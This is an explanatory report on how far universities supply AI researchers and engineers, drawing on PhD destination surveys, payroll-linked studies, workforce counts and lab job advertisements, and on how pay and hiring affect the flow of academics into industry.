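# Academic Researchers as a Source of AI Engineers, and How Pay Shapes the Flow

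## What would it mean for universities to be a pipeline of AI talent?

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence systems learned to do research at a university, as PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Technology companies have long recruited from this group, and much more heavily since 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Commentators often call universities a "pipeline" of AI talent. When professors leave as well as students, the usual term is "brain drain". Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that academics have worried about it more since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

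### The academic ladder and the jobs outside it

An academic career in computing starts with a PhD, a research degree in which a student works under a professor, publishes papers and writes a thesis. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, gives a median of 7 years from the start of graduate school for people who finished in 2023, down from 7.8 years in 2018. Some graduates then take a postdoc, a temporary research job that usually lasts one to five years, which many accept in the hope of a permanent post. Many computer scientists skip this stage, though few biologists do.

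In the United States, the tenure track leads to a permanent professorship. A new hire starts as an assistant professor, and after about six years the university decides whether to grant tenure, which means it can end the job only in narrow circumstances. Those who get tenure usually become associate professors and, some years later, full professors, while those who are denied it normally have to leave. British universities use other titles (lecturer, senior lecturer, reader, professor) and have no exact equivalent of the tenure decision, though the order of the steps is similar. Universities also employ teaching professors, instructors and staff researchers who are not on the tenure track.

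People can leave academia from any of these rungs, and the jobs outside fall roughly into two types. A research scientist designs and runs new research. Companies usually advertise this job to people with publications, which in practice means a PhD or something close to it. An AI engineer builds, trains or deploys AI systems; the category includes machine-learning engineers and research engineers. Suppose an AI lab wants a model that makes fewer mistakes in long calculations. A research scientist might think up a new training method and try it on small models. AI engineers would write the code that runs the method across thousands of chips, and fix it when it crashes. In real labs the same person often does some of both, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each used the title "member of technical staff" for both kinds of worker.

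A doctorate is almost a requirement for research scientists, but an AI engineer can be hired with a bachelor's or master's degree and some years of writing software. AI labs could therefore fill their research scientist posts from universities and still find their engineers elsewhere.

### From Toronto to the departures of 2026

Accounts of AI researchers leaving universities for industry usually begin in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his university lab and joined the company with two of his graduate students. *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, treats the deal as the start of a wider shift of AI research from universities to large technology firms. The deal also shows why such moves are hard to count, since the three could reasonably be recorded as coming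 from either a university or a startup.

In 2015 Uber hired a large group from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in Pittsburgh to build self-driving cars. Axios, in *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, later called this perhaps the most famous poaching case and wrote that Uber "cleaned out" the lab. That is a bit strong, since the centre stayed open, but Uber had hired much of a working team at once, including engineers, whereas Google had hired a professor and two students.

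Many senior academics who joined companies in these years kept a university post. Facebook promoted what it called dual affiliation, in which a professor splits the week between the company and the university. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80% of his time at the company. Jitendra Malik joined Facebook's AI lab in 2018 and kept advising students at Berkeley. Axios counted at least a dozen researchers in such roles at Facebook, which said it tried not to hire too many from any one faculty. The Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the arrangement harmed students and held back research. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let established academics keep their university posts,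 at least part-time, before ChatGPT's release.

Several computer science professors moved to AI labs in 2026, according to a report by the US technology site The Information, relayed by the Chinese journalist 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, on academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign both joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said that faculty departures had risen sharply during the year, and expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry when their leave ended.

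Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describe friends and colleagues giving up academic posts at prestigious institutions, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University joked that academia had a new meme, "I'm joining Anthropic". *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that AI companies also recruited mathematicians and economists that summer.

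The only overall count of professors who have moved to AI companies is a rough one by The Atlantic, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). It found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Students also told The Atlantic that some courses had stopped without warning because the professor had gone on leave to an AI company. Still, 80 people is a small share of the profession. The National Academies report more than 275 US departments that grant doctorates in computing. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, just over half of the departments that replied had between 26 and 75 academic staff, including postdocs and instructors. If 50 is typical, the US departments have about 14,000 academic staff in total, and 80 people would be roughly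 0.6% of them. The true share for computing is probably lower, because the 80 were not all computer scientists and some had left their universities years before.

That calculation is crude, and it treats a leading professor and a first-year postdoc as interchangeable, which no AI lab would do. Still, it shows that a list of famous names is weak evidence of whether universities are a pipeline of AI talent.

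### Three claims in one word

Calling universities a pipeline of AI talent combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that many academic researchers move to AI jobs. The second is that many AI workers come from academic research. The third is that pay and job prospects affect how many researchers move, so more would leave if companies paid more or if professorships became harder to get.

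A small invented example separates the claim about academics from the claim about AI workers. Imagine a country with 1,000 academic AI researchers, 300 of whom leave for AI jobs in a single year. That is 30% of them, and any dean would call it an emergency. In the same year the country's AI companies hire 6,000 people. The other 5,700 come from software firms or straight from bachelor's and master's courses. Academic researchers therefore make up only 5% of the new hires:

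$$\frac{\text{hires from academia}}{\text{all hires}} = \frac{300}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1{,}000}{6{,}000} = 0.30 \times 0.167 = 0.05$$

The fraction in the middle, academic researchers divided by company hires, determines how much the share of academics who leave for companies differs from the share of company hires who come from academia. When companies hire far more people than universities employ, universities can lose most of their researchers to companies and still supply only a small share of the hires. Universities can also supply most of the hires while losing few of their researchers. If an AI lab hires 40 people in a year and 30 of them come from universities, then 75% of its hires are academics. In a country with 10,000 academic AI researchers, those 30 are only 0.3% of the total.

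The average can also hide differences between types of job. If 250 of the 6,000 hires were research scientists, and 200 of those came from academia, universities would have supplied 80% of the research scientists but less than 2% of everyone else. It could then be accurate to say either that AI in this country depends on universities or that it hardly does.

"Come from" is also ambiguous. A person who finished a PhD in 2016, worked at Google for eight years and then joined Anthropic came from industry if we count by previous employer, but from a university if we count by training. Counting by training will always give universities the larger role. Neither method is wrong, but people often quote the two kinds of figure as if they measured the same thing.

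Figures on how many people leave academia can be confused in a similar way. The destination share is the percentage of a year's new PhDs, among those whose job is known, who go to a given sector. The transition rate is the percentage of researchers employed in academia who move to a job outside it within a year. A field could have both an industry destination share of 60% and a transition rate of 2%, because new graduates all have to go somewhere, while most academic researchers stay in their jobs in any given year.

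The claim about pay is harder to test because it concerns causes. In the invented country, suppose that AI companies raise pay by 10% and the number of academics leaving rises from 300 to 330. Economists would say that the flow has an elasticity of 1, because the number of people moving changes by the same percentage as pay. If 300 people leave whatever the companies offer, the elasticity is zero. But pay almost never changes alone. During the pandemic, many universities froze hiring just as technology companies were expanding fast, so a graduate who went into industry in 2021 may have gone for the pay or may have found no faculty job to apply for. The National Academies committee found it difficult to draw strong conclusions from employment data on computing PhDs for 2021 to 2023. The same problem arises with the professors who left in 2026, since 张 attributes their moves mainly to computing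 power that universities can't afford.

Higher pay can redirect this year's graduates immediately, but it can't quickly increase the number of graduates. The National Academies estimate that admitting more PhD students in 2024 would not produce more graduates until around 2029 or 2030.

### Four kinds of data

Data on where new computing PhDs go usually come from surveys of university departments, mainly the Taulbee Survey. Its weakness is that departments choose whether to reply. In 2025, the Computing Research Association invited 226 departments and 141 replied (62%). The year before, it invited 314 and 157 replied (50%). The response rate rose while the number of replies fell because the association invited fewer departments. Response rates also vary by field. In 2025, 68% of computer science departments replied, but only 2 of 15 computer engineering departments did. Large research departments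 may reply more regularly than small ones, so a change in which departments answered could create an apparent trend. The association now bases most of its trend figures on departments that supplied the relevant data every year from 2020 to 2025. This is a sensible fix, though it leaves out departments that reply irregularly.

Departments also lose track of some graduates. If a department knows that 60 of its 100 graduates went to industry and 20 to academia, the industry destination share is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Depending on what the other 20 did, the real share could be from 60% to 80%.

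The US National Science Foundation has surveyed new PhDs directly since 1957 through its Survey of Earned Doctorates. More than 90% of graduates reply, a far higher rate than any department survey gets. But the survey asks about plans at graduation, so someone who takes a postdoc and leaves for an AI lab two years later is still recorded as heading for academia. The results arrive a year or more late, and they cover only doctorates from American institutions, so an engineer in California with a PhD from Beijing is missing. Neither this survey nor the department surveys include AI workers who never did a PhD, so they can help to show how many graduates go to industry but not what share of the AI workforce universities supply. The National Academies also point out that such data give no insight into the reasons behind a trend.

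Tax and payroll records solve some of this, because they follow the same person from job to job and show what each employer paid. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links academic publications to the US Census Bureau's records of workers and employers, tracking the jobs, earnings and research output of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It is probably the best source on academics who leave after their first job. But it excludes AI engineers who have never published a paper, so its percentages may be quite different from those for the AI workforce as a whole. Its figures for how researchers divide between universities and industry also stop at 2019, before ChatGPT and well before the departures of 2026. The underlying records are confidential, so outsiders can't simply download them to check the results.

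Of the four sources, only online professional profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, let analysts start from the companies and include engineers without publications. They are also the messiest source. People write their own profiles and forget to update them, some people have none, coverage of China is thin, and salaries are mostly missing. A "member of technical staff" could be a research scientist or an AI engineer, and a professor on leave may list two employers or only one. Most importantly, analysts have to decide who counts as an AI worker, and that choice can change the academic share even when nobody changes jobs. The share looks small if they count everyone who lists machine learning as a skill, because that includes many data analysts and web developers, and much larger if they count only people with research titles at a few AI labs.

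## How many PhD graduates and academics move to industry?

About six in ten new computing PhDs from American universities go straight into industry, among graduates whose departments know where they went. Professors leave far less often. Roughly one in 200 takes a job outside academia in a given year. Most people who move to industry do so before they hold a permanent academic post.

### New graduates

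According to the Computing Research Association, 61.4% of new US computing PhDs went into industry in 2025. The share was 60.4% in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 60.0% in 2023 and 54.8% in 2024. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025. The figures come from the same 63 departments every year, so the swings don't reflect changes in which departments replied, though they could partly reflect changes in which graduates those departments tracked.

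The number of graduates entering industry can grow even when industry's share of them stays the same. The same departments awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, an increase of about half. If industry hired around 60% of graduates in both years, the number it hired also rose by about half.

For 2025, CRA also gives totals for all the US departments that replied, and these show how much is missing. Of 2,093 graduates, 935 went to industry, 488 to academia, and 92 to government, self-employment or no job at all. The departments didn't know what the other 578 were doing. CRA leaves them out, which gives industry 935 out of 1,515, or 61.7%. To see how much this matters, suppose first that none of the missing graduates went to industry, and then that all of them did:

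$$\frac{935}{2{,}093} = 44.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{935 + 578}{2{,}093} = 72.3\%$$

The true share therefore lies between about 45% and 72%, a range much wider than the year-to-year changes that attract comment. Industry is still very likely to be the largest destination, because academia could have matched it only if at least 77% of the graduates missing from the data had gone there, or an even larger share if any of the rest had joined companies.

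Departments probably lose touch more easily with graduates who join companies than with those who become academics, because academics have public web pages and keep publishing with their old supervisors. If three in four of the missing graduates went to industry, the share would be 65%. But this is a guess, and the survey of graduates discussed below points to a lower figure.

The Canadian data are too incomplete to support firm conclusions. Of the 74 graduates with a known job, 46 (62%) went to industry, but the departments had no information on another 66, so the true share could be from 33% to 80%. Of the Canadian graduates whose location was known, 29% had gone to the United States.

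### AI specialists

These figures cover computing as a whole, including people who wrote their theses on databases or computer networks. The most recent figures for AI alone are in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They also come from the Taulbee Survey and stop at 2024.

In 2022, 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry, 79 to academia and 3 to government. In 2024 the numbers were 288, 145 and 9. Industry's share of the three sectors fell from 77% to 65%, even though companies hired slightly more graduates. The fall is smaller when the total also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. By that measure, industry's share was 70.7% in 2022, according to an older edition of the index quoted by 爱范儿, and 62.75% in 2024. The 77% for 2022 isn't comparable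 with the 62.75% for 2024 because they are shares of different totals.

Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 extra AI PhD graduates since 2022. Stanford HAI concludes that all of the growth went to academia, which is nearly right, and that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. Two years of data on fewer than 450 people a year is weak evidence for that second conclusion. Until recently, CRA also reported trends by adding up whichever departments had replied, so some of the change may reflect a different set of departments. In computing as a whole, most of the fall in industry's share reversed in 2025, but it isn't yet clear whether the same happened in AI.

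The counts are minimums because they include only graduates whose department replied to the survey, classified them under AI and knew where they went after graduating.

### What graduates say they will do

The *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), surveys graduates instead of their departments. Its computing results for the year to June 2024, published in *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, cover 2,256 graduates. Of these, 56.5% had a definite job, 19.6% a definite postdoc, and 22.0% were still looking for a position.

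Industry took 63.0% of the definite jobs. People often quote this kind of figure as the share of PhDs going to industry, but a postdoc doesn't count as a job in this survey, so leaving postdocs out flatters industry. Once we put them back, industry's share of all definite plans is much lower:

$$\frac{0.565 \times 0.630}{0.565 + 0.196} = \frac{0.356}{0.761} \approx 47\%$$

The same calculation gives 56% for 2022 and 55% for 2023. Excluding postdocs, industry's share of jobs in the NCSES tables was 71.0% for 2022 and 69.5% for 2023. The dip in 2024 was almost certainly real, since it appears in reports from both departments and graduates. The number of computing PhDs with a definite industry job also fell, from about 880 in each of the two earlier years to about 800 in 2024, even though more graduates responded.

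The 47% is lower than CRA's 54.8% for the same year, even though both now include postdocs in the denominator (CRA has a single category for academia, which presumably includes them). The most likely reason is timing. NCSES surveys people around the time they finish their PhDs, when more than a fifth are still looking for work. Companies hire year-round, while universities fill many posts months ahead, so people still looking in June may be more likely to end up in a company. Industry's share of the whole class would be about 58% if all of them did and 36% if none did.

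The share going to industry also differs greatly between men and women. Among graduates with definite jobs in 2024, it was 67.1% for men and 49.8% for women.

Among new computing PhDs with jobs lined up, the share going to academic posts other than postdocs fell from 53% (206 of 391) in 2004 to 28% (378 of 1,372) in 2024, according to NCSES. Universities were hiring nearly twice as many of these graduates by 2024, but other employers were hiring more than five times as many.

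Combining the two surveys gives an estimate of 800 to 1,500 people with new American computing PhDs entering industry each year. That figure covers research scientists, AI engineers and people in other jobs, and their employers could be AI labs, banks or chipmakers.

### Three years later

A new PhD's first job may not last long, particularly if it is a postdoc. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) looked instead at where people were working three years after they graduated. The three economists searched online professional profiles gathered by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, for almost 900,000 people who had published at 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023. About 150,000 of them, or one in six, had a clear match, a degree and at least one job.

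Of the PhD graduates from 2005, 39% were in industry after three years, compared with 53% of those from 2020. The share on the tenure track fell from 26% to 15%. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

Academia's share fell by 14 percentage points, 11 of them from the tenure track. The share in other academic jobs, such as postdocs, barely changed. The six companies gained 6 points and all other companies gained 8. The six therefore account for less than half of the shift, although OpenAI and Anthropic are counted among the other companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found the same pattern, if anything slightly sharper, among graduates of the top 50 computer science departments, so weaker students going elsewhere can't explain the shift.

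Of the 2020 graduates in the economists' sample, 53% were in industry three years later, lower than the 60.4% CRA found at graduation. One might expect the share to rise over that time as postdocs leave for companies, but the two groups are quite different. Everyone in the economists' sample had published at a research conference, which probably selects for people who wanted an academic career. Only about 45% of the full sample, which includes people without PhDs, had ever lived or worked in the United States. The sample also relies on online profiles, which could raise its industry share, since people in companies have more reason to keep their profiles up to date.

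| Source | Who is counted | When | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | US computing PhDs with a known outcome | 2024 graduates, first job | 54.8% |
| Stanford HAI | US and Canadian AI PhDs in industry, academia or government | 2024 graduates, first job | 65% |
| NCSES | US computing PhDs with a definite job, without postdocs | 2024 graduates, at graduation | 63.0% |
| NCSES | The same, with postdocs included | 2024 graduates, at graduation | 47% |
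| Miserocchi and colleagues | PhDs worldwide who published at computing conferences | 2020 graduates, three years later | 53% |

This table could be used to argue either that industry takes two thirds of new PhDs or that it takes less than half. CRA's figure is probably the most useful for American computing PhDs in general, provided it is reported with its wide margin of uncertainty.

### Outside North America

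British figures cover all subjects together, so they are a weak guide to computing. They come from *What do researchers do?*, a report by the Careers Research and Advisory Centre. According to Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* (2026), the centre analysed 10,690 people who earned doctorates in 2022–23, about 45% of that year's total. Fifteen months after graduating, 42% of those living in Britain worked in academia, down from about half in earlier surveys.

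The share of British PhDs in university research jobs also fell, from 27% in the 2022 report to 22% in the 2026 one, while the share in research jobs outside universities rose from 10% to 14%. This shift spans all subjects, so AI can't be its main cause. Some of the apparent loss to academia is emigration, since 44% of the graduates working abroad were in university research, twice the share of those who stayed.

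Very few computing PhD graduates of American universities leave to work in other countries, even though these universities train many students from abroad. Of the 1,472 graduates in 2025 whose location CRA reported, 23 took first jobs in China, 20 in the European Union and 4 in India.

### Researchers already working in universities

The best evidence on people who leave academia five or ten years after their PhD is the Becker Friedman Institute study, which tracked the jobs of 42,000 AI researchers.

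The economists began with a database of academic papers, which lists each author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address. For each author, they searched Census Bureau records for people with that name living within 50 miles of the institution. When this produced several candidates, as it often did, they matched the institution to the bureau's register of employers and used payroll records to look for the candidate it had paid within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of author-paper pairs. They could then follow each matched person's jobs even if that person never published again, which matters because many people stop publishing when they join a company.

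Industry's share of these AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number in academia roughly tripled, from 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. AI researchers in industry include people who have only ever worked at a company such as Microsoft. They also include someone who published two AI papers as a student in 2008 and has written software for a bank ever since. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of academics left.

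The transition rate is a better measure of leaving. It rose in every group:

| Academic AI researchers | About 2001 | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

About four in five of the academics who left in 2021 were under 40, and that age group made up about 42% of all the academics. These shares are inferred from the leaving rates, which were 6.6% for academics under 40, 1.1% for older academics and 3.4% overall. At the overall rate, about 400 of 12,000 academics would leave each year. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry within five years.

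Young researchers increasingly moved to large, established firms. The yearly rate at which they joined companies with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Part of this rise may be due to the age cutoff, because Google was founded in 1998 and may only have begun to count as an established firm in 2018.

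This study defines both "industry" and "academia" broadly. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education. Researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into healthcare, so some of them may have moved from a university to a hospital rather than a technology company. "Academia" includes PhD students who have published a paper and are paid as teaching or research assistants. When one of them graduates and joins a company, the study counts this as an academic leaving for industry.

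### From a yearly rate to a six-year risk

A rate of 6.6% a year sounds small, but it adds up. Six years is a natural period to consider, since it is about how long an assistant professor waits for a tenure decision. The chance of staying in academia for one year is 93.4%, and the chance of staying for six years in a row is that figure multiplied by itself six times:

$$1 - (1 - 0.066)^6 = 1 - 0.664 \approx 34\%$$

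About one in three researchers would leave at some point. At the 2010 rate of 4.4%, the share would be 24%. For researchers aged 40 and over, it would be 6% at the 2021 rate.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays at its 2021 level and that the person stays under 40. It treats the rate as annual, although the study looks back over only three quarters. It also counts anyone who leaves, including people who later return.

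The assumption most likely to be wrong is that everyone under 40 has the same chance of leaving each year. Suppose a fifth of young academics are students near the end of their PhDs, who leave at 25% a year, while the rest leave at 2%. The average is still 6.6%, but only 26% of the whole group would have left after six years, because most of the people likely to go would have gone in the first few. Among the less mobile four fifths, just 11% would have left. These numbers are invented, but differences of this kind would lower the six-year total whatever the exact rates. One in three is therefore probably too high for a typical young academic, and much too high for an assistant professor.

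### Professors

CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, another part of the Taulbee Survey for 2025, reports that the 109 departments that responded lost 267 academic staff. Of these, 105 retired and 101 moved to another academic post. Only 20 (7.5%) took a non-academic job, and they came from 14 departments.

That 7.5% is a share of departures, so it can't be compared directly with a transition rate, but it can be roughly converted to one. The 89 departments that CRA uses for its staffing trends had about 3,300 tenured and tenure-track professors, or 37 each. At that size, 109 departments would have about 4,000 professors, and 20 departures would be 0.5% of them in a year. This is about half the rate in the Becker Friedman Institute data for academics aged 40 and over, which is reasonable given that those data include hospitals and staff who aren't professors.

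The count of 20 professors leaving for industry is probably too low. Another 25 people left for "other" or unknown reasons, and 11 went part-time, a group that may include professors who split their week with a company. If all 36 had also gone to industry, the yearly rate would be 1.4%. Professors on leave at AI labs may not be counted as losses because they have not resigned. The survey also predates the departures of 2026, but even if the number leaving for industry tripled that year, it would be only about 1.5% of the total.

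Academic AI researchers more often work part-time for companies than leave academia. In the Becker Friedman Institute data, 11.5% of them had a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The true figures are higher, because the data come from payroll records, which don't include most consulting.

Computing departments also hire from industry. They reported 55 such hires in 2025, out of 414 hires whose previous position they gave, according to CRA. That is nearly three times the number of staff they reported losing to non-academic jobs. But most of the newcomers took teaching posts or other jobs off the tenure track, where they would not usually replace a professor who ran a research group and supervised PhD students.

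## How much of the AI workforce comes from academic research?

Perhaps one in ten of the people who build AI systems in the United States have a PhD. This is a rough estimate, because the most careful count of American AI developers has no information on their education. The share is far higher at the leading AI labs. Anthropic says about half of its technical staff have PhDs.

Workforce studies usually record a person's highest degree, so they count by training and not by previous job.

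### Fourteen million AI workers or half a million

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has used both a very broad definition of an AI worker and a narrow one. *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021) uses the broad one, listing 54 occupations whose members either work on AI or could do so with a little training. About 14 million Americans had one of these jobs in 2018, or 9% of everyone employed. The total counts everyone in these occupations, including software developers who had never worked with a neural network. It also includes graphic designers and aircraft mechanics; the researchers thought the mechanics could learn to repair AI-enabled machines.

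Of the 14 million, 3.6% had a doctorate, compared with 1.5% of all American workers. The share was 2.3% in the group that covers most computer and mathematical jobs, and 9.5% in a second technical group made up largely of engineers and natural scientists. More than half of all the doctorates were in that second group, many of them presumably in subjects like chemistry, so 3.6% probably overstates how many of these people trained in anything close to AI. CSET's later update, also called *The U.S. AI Workforce*, found no significant change in the share with doctorates by 2022.

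CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) used a much narrower definition, counting only jobs that contribute directly to designing, training or deploying AI systems. Experts labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand, and a mixture of keyword rules and language models labelled 50,000 more. The researchers trained a classifier on these and ran it on every US job advertisement in their database since 2010. If half of the advertisements for an occupation were for AI development, they assumed that half of the people already in that occupation did AI development too.

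The new definition gave 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million under the old one. The new number may still be too high, since companies often advertise for skills that their existing staff lack, but it is much closer to what most people mean by AI workers. The most common occupations among the 519,000 are data scientist and data engineer.

The new count has no breakdown by degree, but two rough methods give similar answers. In *AI Pathways*, Magrini and Milde (2025) analysed online profiles for the labour-market data company Lightcast and found that AI engineers were almost five times as likely as the average worker to have a PhD. Since 1.5% of American workers have doctorates, that would mean about 7% of AI engineers do. But people with online profiles are probably better educated than other workers, and if 3% of them had PhDs, the share among AI engineers would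 be nearly 15%.

The other method is to count computing PhDs. According to the National Academies, American universities awarded around 1,000 a year from 1997 to 2003, almost 2,200 in 2008 and more than 3,900 in 2023. Estimating the years in between gives a total of roughly 58,000 since 1997. If all of them now built AI systems in the United States, they would be 11% of the 519,000. But many are professors, work on other kinds of software or have left the country. Including physicists, statisticians and people with foreign PhDs would raise the share. Anything from 5% to 15% is plausible.

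### One year's PhDs and one year's job advertisements

New PhDs are an even smaller part of the market. Departments that replied to the Taulbee Survey reported 2,198 new computing PhDs in 2025, the same year in which Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs:

$$\frac{2{,}198}{331{,}445} \approx 0.7\%$$

That is one new PhD for every 150 advertisements. The survey misses departments that didn't reply, but even the National Academies' broader count of 3,900 new PhDs would equal only 1.2% of the number of advertisements.

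The number of advertisements doesn't match the number of hires, because companies post the same job twice, leave advertisements up for jobs they never fill, and sometimes hire several people through one listing. If only one advertisement in five led to a hire, there would be about 66,000 hires. The 2,198 PhDs would equal 3.3% of them, and the 3,900 would equal 5.9%. Even these percentages are upper limits, because about four in ten graduates don't go into industry and many who do never work on AI. Although the exact share is uncertain, employers have to fill the great majority of AI development jobs with people who are not fresh from a computing PhD.

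*OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (Dear Hueman, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026. Most of the 3,500 new employees would not be researchers. In March, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles and 12% of Anthropic's. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies.

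If OpenAI's hiring matched its advertisements, about 245 of 3,500 jobs (7%) would be in research. Between 800 and 1,500 people with new American computing PhDs enter industry each year, enough to fill those jobs at least three times over. OpenAI would not want most of them, and it also hires experienced people from its rivals. But PhD holders are sufficient in number for a lab to fill all its research jobs with them if it wants to.

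### What the labs disclose about their staff

Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. It adds that plenty of its staff never went to college. The figures are rounded, the page is meant to encourage applications, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted.

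The two halves may also overlap. A physicist with a doctorate and no background in machine learning would belong to both. The share of technical staff who did a PhD and already knew machine learning could in principle be anywhere from zero to half. The figure also covers only technical staff. Because so much of Anthropic's recruitment is now in sales, the share of PhDs among all employees is probably well below half.

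The superintelligence team that Meta set up in 2025 is a more extreme case. According to NDTV's *List of 44 People in Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*, a social media user published a supposedly internal list of 44 members, about 75% of whom had PhDs and 70% of whom were researchers. The list came from an anonymous employee and may be wrong, but shares that high would be unsurprising for a small team built by recruiting established researchers from Meta's rivals.

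| Who is counted | Number of people | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| All US workers, 2018 | About 157 million | 1.5% |
| CSET's broad AI workforce, 2018 | 14 million | 3.6% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs within it | 4.8 million | 2.3% |
| US AI developers, 2026 | 519,000 | Perhaps 5% to 15% |
| Anthropic's technical staff | Not disclosed | About half |
| Leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team | 44 | About 75% |

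### What job advertisements require

Google DeepMind's job advertisements in 2026 set different requirements for research scientists and AI engineers. Google's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026) required at minimum a PhD in machine learning "or equivalent practical experience", along with contributions to peer-reviewed publications. Google's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026) had similar minimum requirements, but a single submitted paper was enough. Google's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) required only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus five years of software development, though a PhD was an advantage.

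Research scientist jobs don't always require a PhD. Google's *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) was open to people with a bachelor's or master's degree and two years of relevant experience. For *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, posted on Google DeepMind's own job board, the company wanted a record of peer-reviewed publications but listed the PhD as a preference. Five advertisements from one company are a small sample, but four were for research scientists, and none of those four strictly required a PhD. In three of the four, Google wanted evidence of having done research, which most people acquire during a PhD.

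Anthropic's requirements also vary. For full-time jobs, it generally requires a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", according to a notice it attached to one of its training programmes. But in an advertisement for a job that combined research with engineering, it listed a master's or a PhD among the qualifications.

Outside the labs, employers rarely require a doctorate. BHEF, an American association of business and university leaders, looked at Connecticut job advertisements that mentioned AI skills. The minimum was a bachelor's degree in 54% of them, a master's in 6% and a PhD or professional degree in 2%, while 27% listed no education requirement. The advertisements covered all kinds of jobs in one small state, including many that only involve using AI.

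The trade body CompTIA found that just over half of employers prefer a master's degree or doctorate when they hire for AI, CIO Dive reported. A preference is much weaker than a minimum requirement. The figure also can't show how many employers want a PhD, because it combines the two degrees and far more people have a master's.

### Ways into AI without a PhD

The most common alternative to a PhD is a bachelor's or master's degree. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, attributes the past decade's growth in AI-relevant graduates to these degrees. The National Academies estimate that American universities award fewer than one PhD for every ten bachelor's degrees in computing.

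Most of these graduates don't go straight into AI. Magrini and Milde found that 31% of AI engineers began their careers in AI-related jobs, while most of the others held two different roles first. About 20% started outside science and technology. Only 11% of AI engineers' qualifications were specifically in AI, which suggests that a typical engineer studied something like computer science, worked with software or data for some years, and learned machine learning on the job.

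Chinese labs recruit less experienced people than American labs do. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that six Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 years at leading American labs. Part of that gap arises because postings with no stated requirement were counted as zero, but the Chinese average is still only 3.4 years among postings that give a number. Nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles were for campus recruitment. This makes universities a more direct source of staff in China than in the United States, though the figures don't show how many of the recruits have PhDs.

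A few people enter through company residencies, which are paid jobs with training for people new to AI research. OpenAI began its six-month Residency in April 2022. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* invited self-taught engineers as well as researchers from fields such as physics and neuroscience. It promised to consider applicants "regardless of formal credentials", but required excellent programming and comfort with advanced mathematics. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the programme takes around 30 people a year and that nearly everyone who does well gets a permanent offer. Thirty people would be less than 1% of the 3,500 that OpenAI planned to add in 2026, and some of the 30 come from academic research in other subjects.

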